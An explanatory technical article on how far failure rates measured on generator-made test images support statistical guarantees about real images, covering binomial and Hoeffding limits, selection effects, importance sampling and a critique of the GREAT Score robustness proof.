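# Statistical guarantees for classifier failure rates measured on generated images

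## What a failure rate on generated images measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to an image, such as "stop sign" to a photograph or "COVID-19" to a chest scan. Its failure rate is the share of images that it labels wrongly. Developers usually estimate this rate on a test set, a collection of real images that people have labeled correctly. Some now test instead on images from a generative model, a program trained on existing images to produce new ones. These images are easy to produce, so a tester can make a very large number of them, count the failures and compute a confidence limit for the failure rate. The limit holds for images from that generator. Whether it also holds for real photographs or scans depends on how the generated images relate to the real ones.

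### Two distributions, one failure set

The usual argument for testing on real images relies on the rarely stated assumption that the test images come from the same distribution as the images that will arrive later. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) observe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning depends on this assumption. Testing on generated images drops it, so there are two distributions to consider, one for the generated images and one for the images that will arrive later.

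Let P, the real distribution, be the distribution of images and correct labels that the classifier will meet in use. P depends on the deployment. For a hospital, it reflects the patients, the scanners and how often the disease occurs there. Let Q, the generator distribution, be the distribution of images and assigned labels that a generative model produces under given sampling settings. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) point out in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* that users often make Q differ from P on purpose, for example by generating extra cases of a rare adverse event.

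For a fixed classifier f, the failure set F contains every image x with label y for which f(x) ≠ y. This set depends only on the classifier, but P and Q differ in how much probability they give it. The real failure rate is P(F), the probability that an image-label pair drawn from P is in F. The generator failure rate is Q(F). *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) uses nearly the same setup, but assumes that P and Q share a single rule for labelling a given image, so they differ only in which images appear and how often. That assumption may not hold for an actual generated test set, because its labels come from the generation procedure.

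### How a generator makes a labelled image

Both main families of image generator start from random numbers, called the latent vector. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), a neural network maps the latent vector to an image in a single pass. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make this harder. *Generative Models* (2026) describes this as replacing an intractable problem, estimating a probability density without labels, with an ordinary supervised one. For diffusion models, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a forward process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that runs in reverse. To make a new image, the program draws an array of Gaussian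 noise and removes the noise in steps. With a deterministic sampler, as *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes, all the randomness lies in that initial array, so the same noise, prompt and settings reproduce the same image. Other samplers add fresh noise at every step.

Q depends on the settings used to generate the images. Lai and colleagues discuss guidance, an extra term during sampling that steers the image towards what the user asked for. Turning guidance up changes the mix of images that the same trained network produces, which changes Q and possibly Q(F). A failure rate on generated images therefore means little unless the settings are reported with it.

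The label can come from a class condition, which the model takes as an input along with the noise. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) used such a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the model captured some classes more faithfully than others. Text-to-image models take a prompt instead, and the tester reads the label off the prompt. In both cases the label is set before the image is generated, and the image may not match it. A tester can also generate the image first and have another classifier label it, but the labels will then include that classifier's mistakes. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) used a "teacher" classifier in this way when building training sets.

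### Why testers use generated images

Most of the reasons come from medicine. Hospitals hold their images separately and under privacy rules, and labelling takes expert time. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) lists these obstacles and adds that the resulting gaps limit the evaluation of models on clinically important subgroups. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration make a similar point about rare diseases and underrepresented populations. Even a fairly large test set may hold only a few dozen images from a small group, and a failure rate measured on so few is mostly noise.

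van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, proposed a remedy, mainly for tabular data: train a generative model on the real test set, generate many more records for the small group, and evaluate on those. They concede that this may seem counterintuitive, since the generator adds no new information. Any gain has to come from relationships that the generator picks up across the whole dataset and carries over to the small group. If the small group follows different relationships, the extra records will be wrong in a way that their number conceals.

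Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, applied the idea to chest CT. They adapted Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public text-to-image model, to produce CT slices from prompts that state a patient's age, sex and COVID-19 status. They then tested classifiers trained on real slices from other patients on both real and generated slices. To check whether the generated slices matched their prompts, they used separately trained classifiers. These identified COVID-19 status with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.99, where 1 means perfect separation of sick from healthy. Sex matched the prompt in about 85% of cases. Age group matched in only 33% to 37%, against 20% by chance, although errors by the age classifier may account for some of the mismatches.

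Driving researchers use generated data because road tests are dangerous and expensive, and failures are rare. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to generate failure cases at a four-way intersection. The model produces traffic scenarios, not images. Unlike the CT generator, it was built to find failures, so the share of its scenarios that end in failure does not estimate how often failures occur on the road. Generators built for other purposes can also spread their output unevenly. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, reports generated scenarios that cluster in some regions and leave others sparse. It also reports cases of mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a narrow range of outputs.

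### Sampling error and mismatch error

A classifier that fails on 20 of 10,000 generated images has an observed failure rate of 0.2%. The sample size is realistic because the test set of *GenSyn10* (2026), a generated counterpart to CIFAR-10, has 10,000 images. The failure rate is low, since the best of the tested classifiers trained on real CIFAR-10 images labelled 96.86% of the *GenSyn10* images correctly. What do the 20 failures tell us about real images?

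Write n for the number of generated images and k for the number of failures. The gap between the observed rate and the rate that matters splits into two parts:

k/n − P(F) = [k/n − Q(F)] + [Q(F) − P(F)]

The first bracket is the sampling error, which arises because the tester saw only a finite sample from Q. If the images are drawn independently, its typical size is proportional to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many images make it about ten times smaller. The second bracket is the mismatch error. It does not depend on n, so even a tester who generates a billion images, and therefore knows Q(F) almost exactly, learns nothing more about how far Q(F) is from P(F).

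Recht and colleagues used a similar split to explain why classifiers did worse on new versions of real test sets. They rebuilt the test sets of two photograph benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ImageNet images, while chance accounts for only about one point either way at 95% confidence with 10,000 images. The ranking of the classifiers barely changed, which counts against the theory that developers had tuned them to the old test images. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to a systematic difference between the old and new image distributions. This difference arose even though the new images were real photographs from the same source, chosen by people following the same written rules, so it shouldn't be taken for granted that generated images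 match the real distribution.

Mismatch error can have either sign. On the CT data, Ibrahim and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.9960 on 16,761 real slices and 0.9869 on the same number of generated ones, averaged over five training runs of the classifier. The failure rate was therefore 0.40% on real slices and 1.31% on generated ones, more than three times as high. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found the opposite in classifiers that had trained on generated images. For all thirteen generators in its comparison, accuracy was higher on new images from the same generator than on real ones. In the most extreme case, accuracy was 99.2% on generated images and 10.3% on real ones, so the generated test alone would have given no reason not to deploy the classifier.

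Odunlami and colleagues deliberately widened the gap further by training a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones. Its error was at most 0.5% on generated images and up to 99.25% on real images. They note that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. Across 90 ordinary architectures, all trained on generated images, the error rates on generated and real images rose and fell together, with a squared correlation of up to 0.92. This correlation is useful for choosing between classifiers, but it does not determine the real failure rate, because two quantities can correlate strongly even when one is several times the other.

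A generated test set gives a better estimate than a real one when its mismatch with real images causes less error than sampling does in the real set. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a small real test set and a large generated one against a much larger real reference, subgroup by subgroup, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (a measure of classifier quality on which 1 is perfect). In subgroups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the generated images came closer to the reference, with an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.183 for the real images. In larger subgroups the real images came closer, with an average error of 0.070, compared with 0.178 for the generated images. This pattern is expected when real images carry only sampling error and generated images carry mostly mismatch error. However, the comparison somewhat favors the generated images, because the generator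 was trained on 62,829 of the 87,798 slices from which both real sets came, and its images may therefore be closer to those patients than to new ones.

### What the step to real images assumes

To get from 20 failures in 10,000 generated images to a claim about P(F), a tester needs four premises:

1. The images are independent draws from Q.
2. The tester fixed the classifier before drawing them.
3. The assigned labels are correct.
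4. Q and P match on the failure set.

The tester largely controls whether the images are independent, but can lose independence without noticing. A program that reuses random seeds produces repeated images, and 10,000 of them then contain less evidence than 10,000 independent images would. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* enlarged its datasets up to twenty times by running the same prompts with new seeds. Images made this way are independent draws for that list of prompts. If the prompts in Q are meant to vary too, 10,000 images from fifty prompts provide little evidence about the failure rate on a new prompt. Fixing the number of images per class, as *GenSyn10* did with 1,000 each, is also not strictly independent sampling from Q, but it does no harm because it cannot make the observed rate more variable than independent draws with the same class proportions would.

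Assuming a fixed classifier guards against what Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap. A developer who inspects the failures, adjusts the classifier and measures it again on the same images will report a rate that is too low. With a generator, the developer can easily avoid this by drawing new images after every change. Shared training data is a different problem. If the classifier and the generator learned from the same photographs, fresh random numbers still give independent draws, but the generated images may resemble the classifier's training images and so be easier to classify than real ones. This would lower Q(F) relative to P(F), so it is a form of mismatch. *Beyond Real Data* trained the classifier and the generator on separate sets of images.

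Wrong labels are technically also a form of mismatch, since Q pairs images with their assigned labels and P pairs them with correct ones. They deserve a separate premise because a person can check them by looking at the images. If the prompt asks for a cat and the model draws a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" adds to the failure count, while one that answers "cat" does not.

Careful testing cannot guarantee that the failure set F has the same probability under the generated distribution Q as under the real distribution P. This condition is weaker than P = Q, since the distributions may differ in other ways as long as Q(F) = P(F). A tester who only wants assurance that the real failure rate is no higher than the rate on generated images needs only P(F) ≤ Q(F). Artificial-looking images may therefore be adequate if their artificiality doesn't change the classifier's answers. Realism doesn't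 ensure that images are suitable, and Kahaki and colleagues warn that a synthetic scan can look right and score well on the usual fidelity metrics while containing an anatomically implausible structure. Because F depends on the classifier, a generator that is suitable for testing one classifier can give misleading results for another.

In the running example, suppose the classifier reads road signs and Q(F) is exactly 0.2%. Suppose the generator reproduces reality perfectly except that it never draws snow-covered signs, which make up 1% of real images, and the classifier fails on half of those. The real failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.2% + 1% × 50%, or about 0.7%, which is 70 failures in 10,000 images where the test found 20. Now suppose instead that all 20 failures were on images with a defect that no camera produces. The real rate could then be close to zero. The test result is the same in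 both cases, and more images from the same generator would not distinguish them. If the draws are independent and the classifier is fixed, the test does support a conclusion about Q(F), and the strength of that conclusion depends only on the number of failures (20) and the number of images (10,000).

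## Confidence limits for the failure rate under the generator

Consider a test in which the classifier makes no mistakes. Its generator failure rate Q(F) may still be above zero, because a classifier that rarely fails will often get through a finite test without failing. If Q(F) = q, it labels one generated image correctly with probability 1 − q, and n independent images correctly with probability (1 − q)^n. The larger q is, the less likely such a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which the probability of a clean run drops to 5%:

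(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10,000 images the limit is about 0.03%. The simpler formula 3/n is accurate enough for most purposes, because (1 − q)^n is close to e^(−qn) when q is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and credited it to Hanley. They worried that some surgeons reported having no complications as if that meant there was no risk. By this rule, a surgeon with no complications in 300 operations can rule out only a complication rate above 1%.

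Solving for n gives the test size needed to support a given claim. The table also shows how much larger the test must be if one failure occurs, or if 99% confidence is required.

| Claimed generator failure rate | Images needed, no failures, 95% | Images needed, one failure, 95% | Images needed, no failures, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |
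| below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 46,050 |
| below 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,743,863 | 4,605,168 |

Even the last row is feasible, since generating three million images at one per second takes 35 days. The labels are a bigger obstacle. If the generator draws the wrong object for one prompt in 10,000, a perfect classifier will still appear to fail on about 300 of the three million images, and someone will have to look at each of them.

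### The exact limit and Hoeffding's inequality

When the classifier fails on some of the images, the same reasoning applies to the number of failures. For n independent images, this number K follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of k or fewer failures is

Pr(K ≤ k) = Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. The exact limit, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the largest q for which this probability is still at least 5%. With k = 0 the sum reduces to (1 − q)^n, which gives the zero-failure limit again. There is no simple formula for other values of k, but statistical software computes the limit immediately. For 20 failures in 10,000 images it is about 0.29%. A tester who also wants a lower limit can allow 2.5% for error on each side, and the interval then runs from 0.12% to 0.31%.

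Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that needs only a pocket calculator. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Q(F) ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With δ = 0.05, the running example gives 0.2% + 1.22%, or about 1.4%, which is nearly five times the exact limit from the same data. Hoeffding's limit is higher because its margin does not depend on k, so the margin has to be wide enough for every possible failure rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. The outcome for a single image (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) has a standard deviation of 0.5 at a failure rate of 50% but only 0.045 at 0.2%, so at 0.2% the observed rate varies about eleven times less than Hoeffding's inequality allows for.

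At moderate failure rates the choice matters much less. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the example of a classifier with 38 errors in 100 cases. At 90% confidence, the Hoeffding interval runs from 0.26 to 0.50 and the exact one from 0.30 to 0.47. Langford also lists an approximation whose margin shrinks with the observed rate:

k/n + √(2(k/n) ln(1/δ) / n) + 2 ln(1/δ) / n

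In the running example it gives 0.37%, so most of the excess in Hoeffding's limit comes from ignoring the low rate. That excess makes Hoeffding's limit useless for very rare failures. Showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 after a run with no failures takes about 1.5 million images with Hoeffding's limit, but only 2,995 with the exact limit.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for averages of any quantity between 0 and 1, while the binomial calculation needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. Results about averaged scores need inequalities of this more general kind. An example is the sample-size theorem for GREAT Score, a robustness measure computed on generated images. There is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for failure counts, and even less to use the common shortcut of taking the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors. When a test finds no failures, the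 estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width, as if a finite test could prove that the classifier never fails. Langford recommends the exact binomial limit instead.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level means that if a tester repeated the whole test many times with new images, at most 5% of the resulting limits would be lower than Q(F). The calculation does not give the probability that a particular limit, such as 0.29%, is too low, because Q(F) is fixed and only the images are random.

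Saying that Q(F) is below 0.29% with 95% probability requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. If all rates were equally plausible, the Bayesian limit for 20 failures in 10,000 images is also about 0.29%. A prior based on the record of similar classifiers could raise or lower this limit, especially when the test produced few failures.

For very reliable classifiers, the exact upper limit is too low less than 5% of the time. With 10,000 images, the limit is always at least 0.03%, so it is never too low for a classifier whose failure rate under the generator is below 0.03%.

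These confidence limits apply only to the failure rate under the generator, Q(F), and not to the real failure rate, P(F). In the earlier example of the missing snow-covered signs, a limit of 0.29% is correct for Q(F) but far too low for P(F).

### Why image size and classifier size do not matter

The formulas don't depend on the number of pixels in an image or the number of weights in the classifier, because they count only whether the classifier got each image wrong. The distribution of the number of failures depends only on n and Q(F). For the same n, a small network tested on thumbnails and a huge one tested on high-resolution scans will have the same distribution of failure counts if their generator failure rates are equal. Langford therefore states the result for an arbitrary space of inputs and without reference to any set of possible classifiers.

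The usual advice that larger models need more data applies to training. When the same images are used both to choose a classifier and to measure its failure rate, the limit has to allow for every classifier the developer might have chosen, and there are usually more of these for a larger model. A test on new images needs no such allowance, whatever the model's size, provided that those images play no part in the choice.

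### Choosing the best classifier on the test images

Suppose a developer tests 100 classifiers on the same 10,000 generated images and keeps the best one. Each has a generator failure rate of 0.03%, very slightly above the limit for a run with no failures, so each has a 5% chance of such a run. If the classifiers fail independently, the chance that at least one has no failures is over 99%. The developer will almost certainly report a limit that is too low, even though the calculation for each classifier was correct.

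The union bound provides a correction. The probability that at least one of M limits is too low is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being too low. Calculating each limit with an error probability of 0.05/M therefore keeps the total at 5%, however much the classifiers' failures overlap. Hoeffding's limit becomes

k/n + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

To adjust the exact limit for a choice among M classifiers, the tester replaces 5% with 5%/M in the binomial calculation. With 100 classifiers, the limit after a test with no failures rises from about 3/n to 7.6/n. If the best classifier had 20 failures in 10,000, its limit rises from 0.29% to about 0.39%. The correction grows only with the logarithm of M, so with a million classifiers the limit after no failures is 16.8/n.

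Langford proves that no correction can be much smaller without further information, using a constructed example in which the classifiers' errors are independent. Real classifiers often fail on the same images, which makes the correction larger than necessary. No correction is needed if all the classifiers are identical, or if the developer tests the selected classifier on new images.

### Changing the test after seeing results

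Testers can also let results influence which images they use. A tester who sees many failures in night scenes might remove "at night" from the prompts, which changes Q. At best, a limit based on the remaining images applies to the new Q. Even then it may be too low, because the tester chose the new prompts knowing that these images produced few failures.

The union bound can handle such decisions if the tester listed the options in advance. Ten yes-or-no decisions lead to at most 1,024 combinations of classifier and prompts, so M = 1,024 and the limit after a clean run is 9.9/n. Langford describes a similar method for training algorithms, which records each choice the algorithm makes and loosens the bound to account for the alternatives. But if the tester thinks of a new remedy after looking at the failures, nobody can count the remedies that different failures would have suggested, so a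 valid limit requires new images.

Deciding when to stop based on the results causes a similar problem. Suppose a classifier's failure rate under the generator is exactly 0.1%, and a tester wants to show that it is lower. According to the table, either 2,995 images with no failures or 4,742 with at most one would support the claim, and the classifier has about a 5% chance of meeting each standard. If the tester stops after 2,995 images with no failures but otherwise continues to 4,742 and accepts one failure, the chance of passing rises to 7.6%. If the tester instead discards any batch of 2,995 that contains a failure and starts again, the chance of passing within ten batches is 40%. A tester can avoid this by fixing the number of images in advance, or by dividing the 5% among a planned number of looks at the data.

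### Near-duplicate images

Whether near-duplicates make a limit invalid depends on how the tester produced them. A generator with mode collapse may turn independent latent vectors into very similar images. These are still independent draws from Q, so the limit holds for Q, even though Q has little variety. Deleting the near-duplicates would make the limit unreliable, because the remaining images would no longer be a random sample from Q.

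The images are not independent if the tester draws 1,000 latent vectors and makes ten small variations of each. In the worst case, the classifier gets all ten variations right or all ten wrong, so the 10,000 images are equivalent to only 1,000 independent ones. If the classifier makes no errors, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is then 0.3%, ten times the limit for 10,000 independent images. For less extreme cases, survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 10,000 images are equivalent to about 3,600 independent ones.

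Langford assumes that the examples come from an unknown source, and he calls their independence the only unverifiable assumption in his analysis. Testers who run their own generator can largely check independence by recording the random seeds.

### Searching for failures

Some testers use a generator to look for failures instead of measuring how common they are. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) did this in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*. They used StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts the latent vector into "style" values that control image features such as shape and thickness. They trained it on handwritten digits, half of them blurred and noisy, and examined a classifier with 97% accuracy on test data. For each style value, they calculated the gradient of the classifier's score for the correct digit, which shows how quickly the score changes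 with that value. They then started from an average image of each digit and shifted one influential style value at a time until the score fell to 0.5. Some shifts added noise, while others deformed the digit or hid part of it.

These images show that the classifier can fail, as long as a person would still read the digit as labelled, but they don't give a failure rate. The search continues until the classifier is about to change its answer, so the share of failures found depends on the stopping rule and would be much the same for a classifier with a far lower Q(F). Finding no failures doesn't establish a low rate either, because the search may have missed them. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, accordingly treats falsification (searching for failures) and failure probability estimation as separate techniques.

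### Getting a rate from a search

A tester can still get a rate from steered sampling by correcting for the steering. Let g(z) be the density from which the generator normally draws its latent vector z, usually a standard normal distribution. Let h(z) be a density that the tester uses instead, called the proposal, which makes failures more common. The tester draws z₁, …, zₙ from h, generates the images and calculates

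estimate of Q(F) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[the classifier fails on the image from zᵢ] × g(zᵢ)/h(zᵢ)

The bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the proposal makes a latent vector 50 times as likely as usual, a failure there counts as one fiftieth of a failure. Over repeated samples, the estimate averages exactly Q(F), provided h(z) is above zero wherever g(z) is above zero and the classifier fails. This method, called importance sampling, requires the densities of the latent vectors but not the image densities, which are much harder to compute for most generators. Any fresh noise the generator adds while making the image counts as part of z, and so does the prompt if the tester steers that too.

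Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) applied this method to simulated robots, racing cars and aircraft in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*. A normalizing flow is a generative model that can run backwards, from an output to its latent vector, so they could find the latent vectors of known failures and build a proposal around them. For diffusion models, *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) treats guidance towards failures as importance sampling of the original model. It confirms that such guidance makes failures more common only if the steering score is higher for failures than for other outputs.

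The formula does not apply to the StyleGAN2 search. In the full-size model, 512 random numbers determine 9,088 style values, so changing a single style value will generally give a combination that no latent vector produces. The resulting image has no g(z) to put in the formula, and ordinary sampling would never generate it.

Importance sampling saves the most work when failures are rare and concentrated in a small part of the input space. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested language models on variations of school mathematics problems. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million would take about ten million ordinary samples. But on one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues first sampled inputs uniformly, then repeatedly shifted the sampling distribution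 towards inputs that caused failures. This reduced the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156. They left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures for a reliable estimate, so they did not demonstrate that the method works where failures are rarest.

The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability under the generator, and would estimate the failure rate with no sampling error. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that learning to approximate this proposal takes many examples of failures, which the tester lacks.

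A poor proposal can give a badly wrong rate. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, simulated a car with automatic braking and saw no crashes in 10,000 ordinary runs. With a simple proposal, the car crashed in 77 of 100 runs, and the weighted estimate of the crash rate was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. With a proposal that learned from earlier runs, it crashed in only 52 of 100, but the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is 33 orders of magnitude higher. The simple proposal had mostly produced extremely unlikely crashes and missed the likelier ones. Its standard error was only 18% of the estimate, so it did not reveal the problem. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn of dangerous underestimates of this kind that no diagnostic detects. *Amplify, Locate,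 Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses importance sampling only to cross-check another estimate, partly because a sample of practical size can miss failures that the proposal rarely produces.

A confidence limit that allows for this risk needs a cap on the weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a proposal that draws a share α of the samples from the failure-seeking distribution and the rest from the normal one. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), and any failure that the search would miss can still turn up among the normal draws. The exact binomial limit no longer applies, because weighted failures are not simply ones and zeros. Dietrich and colleagues replace it with

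Q(F) ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Z is the average weighted failure and V is its sample variance. The tester must fix the proposal before drawing the images that go into the formula.

The last term makes this limit loose in small tests. Suppose Q(F) is 0.2% and a test uses 10,000 images, half drawn from an ideal failure-seeking distribution and half drawn from the generator as usual. The standard error of the estimate is then 22 times smaller than with ordinary sampling, but the 95% limit is typically about 0.38%, compared with 0.29% for an ordinary test with 20 failures. If no failures are found, the limit is 0.17% with importance sampling and 0.03% with ordinary sampling. When Q(F) is 0.2%, the two methods give about the same limit at 100,000 images, and at a million the importance sampling limit exceeds 0.2% by about a third as much as the ordinary limit does.

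## Published guarantees that rest on a generator

The binomial limit applies only to how often a classifier gets the generator's images wrong. Several published guarantees use a generator to support stronger claims, such as that a classifier resists deliberate tampering or that it gives the right answer on every image in a continuous family. Most appeared between 2018 and 2023, and their proofs depend on the generator in different ways.

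Many of these works concern adversarial robustness. A change to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier change its answer. Let Δ(x) be the size of the smallest change to the image x that lets an attacker change the classifier's answer, measured as the Euclidean distance between the old and new pixel values.

### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, a paper that they revised in 2024, set out to estimate the average of Δ over a whole distribution instead of a fixed test set. They had no way to sample from P without limit, so they averaged over Q. Finding Δ exactly is also too slow for large networks, and they replaced it with a score that needs only the classifier's outputs. Suppose the classifier gives each class k a confidence f_k between 0 and 1, and let c be the assigned class. The score of a generated image G(z) is

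g(G(z)) = √(π/2) × max{ f_c(G(z)) − max_{k≠c} f_k(G(z)), 0 }

The score g of a generated image is 0 if the classifier gets it wrong, and otherwise proportional to the correct class's lead over the runner-up, up to a maximum of √(π/2), or about 1.25. The classifier's GREAT Score is the average of g over the generated images. Computing it takes one run of the classifier per image, so it was 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

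Theorem 1 states that the expected value of g under the generator is no higher than the expected value of Δ under the generator. If so, the score is a certified lower bound on average robustness. Theorem 2 concerns the sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over n generated images is within ε of the expected value if

n ≥ 32e × ln(2/δ) / ε²

The main experiments used 500 images. At δ = 0.05, Theorem 2 then gives an ε of about 0.80, which is too large to be useful because the 17 classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 had scores between 0.11 and 0.58. (The proof omits a factor of √(π/2), and restoring it raises ε to about 1.0.) Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the same 500 scores, gives a margin of about 0.076. Theorem 2 would require about 55,000 images to give the same margin. With a union bound over all 17 classifiers, the Hoeffding margin is about 0.10, which is enough to separate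 the strongest classifiers from the weakest but not those in the middle of the table from one another.

Both theorems are about Q. The algorithm picks each class with equal probability, so images of a disease that affects one patient in a hundred would make up half of a two-class test. Li and colleagues call it "crucial" that the generator approximates the true distribution well. In support, they cite convergence theorems for certain GANs. They also report that when generators had a better Inception Score (a common measure of image quality and variety), the resulting classifier rankings were closer to those on RobustBench, a leaderboard that uses real test images. However, the classifiers withstood attacks more often on the generated images than on real ones.

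Li and colleagues also tested six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 500 generated faces for each of four groups. All six scored lower on faces with eyeglasses, and one dropped from 0.973 to 0.547. The labels treated as correct came from another gender classifier, whose mistakes may account for some of the drop.

### A gap in the proof of Theorem 1

Theorem 1's lower bound can exceed the average of Δ that it is supposed to bound, and neither more images nor a better generator would fix this. Changing any classifier's outputs to 1 for the class it picks and 0 for the rest leaves its decisions, and therefore Δ, the same for every image, but each correct answer now scores 1.25. If this classifier labels every generated image correctly, but a change of size 0.01 is enough to fool it on each one, the average of Δ is 0.01 while the supposed lower bound is 1.25.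 The theorem allows this classifier because it requires only that the outputs lie between 0 and 1.

The error is in the last of the proof's three steps. The first step is the known result that if the correct class leads by m, and the lead can change by at most L per unit of pixel change, then no attack smaller than m/L succeeds. L is hard to compute for a neural network, so the second step uses a lemma about averages. When a function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, moving the center of the noise by one unit changes the average by at most √(2/π). The third step applies this lemma to the classifier's lead, averaged over the latent vector z.

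But the noise here is in the latent vector, so the lemma limits the effect of shifting every z by the same amount. The proof applies it to a shift in the pixels, from G(z) to G(z) + δ, which the lemma doesn't cover. Even if it did, the inequality would only apply to a single δ added to every image, and an attacker can choose a different δ for each.

The lemma does support a claim about a slightly different set of generated images. If the center of the latent distribution moves by less than the GREAT Score, the classifier's average lead stays above zero. This may be useful to know, but it doesn't show that the classifier can withstand changes to the pixels.

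The same formula is a valid certificate for classifiers that use randomized smoothing with noise of standard deviation 1. Such a classifier adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and averages its outputs over the noisy copies. For each image it classifies correctly, g is a true lower bound on Δ. But pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of this size obscures the image. Using a smaller standard deviation σ reduces the certified distance in proportion to σ. The classifiers in the experiments did not use randomized smoothing.

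Li and colleagues checked the theorem by attacking the classifiers. On 20 images, and on average for all 17 classifiers, the score was below the size of the smallest successful change the attack found. This is weaker support than it looks, because an attack gives only an upper limit on Δ, and a score below that limit can still be above Δ. The comparison also included only classifiers with some resistance to attack, and the bound would fail most clearly for the others.

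A calibration step in the paper rescales the confidences without changing which class comes first. It raised one classifier's score from 0.124 to 1.116, although Δ stayed the same for every image, which shows how loosely the score depends on robustness. Calibration also raised the rank correlation with RobustBench from 0.66 to 0.90, so GREAT Score may be a useful quick way to rank classifiers. However, the calibration requires attacks on generated images, and the method was meant to avoid attacks.

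### A limit on every classifier

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved that no classifier can be very robust if the images come from a smooth generator with Gaussian latent vectors. A generator is smooth in this sense if moving the latent vector by a distance r moves the image by at most L × r, for some constant L.

Suppose a classifier divides the latent space into two classes, each with probability 1/2. Latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution, so at least Φ(r) of them lie within a distance r of any given class, wherever the border runs. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Because this bound holds for both classes, at least 2Φ(r) − 1 of the latent vectors lie within r of one that gets the other label. This is 68% for r = 1 and 95% for r = 2. At least 95% of the generated images are therefore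 within 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. A typical vector in a 512-dimensional latent space has a length of about 23, so a distance of 2 is small by comparison.

The GREAT Score proof is missing a step that converts distances between latent vectors into distances between images. The generator's smoothness supplies that step, but only for an upper limit on robustness. A lower limit would have to cover every small change to the pixels, and most of those changes lead to images that the generator cannot produce.

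Fawzi and his coauthors extend the limit to real images by adding the generator's Wasserstein distance from reality, which is the least average distance that generated images must move to become real ones. The extended limit is useful only if this distance is small compared with the attacks, which have a size of 0.5 on RobustBench. A single smooth generator is also an odd model of separate classes. Its latent space has no gaps, so it must produce some images that are part cat and part dog, and every classifier must place a boundary somewhere among them, though such images may be rare among real photographs.

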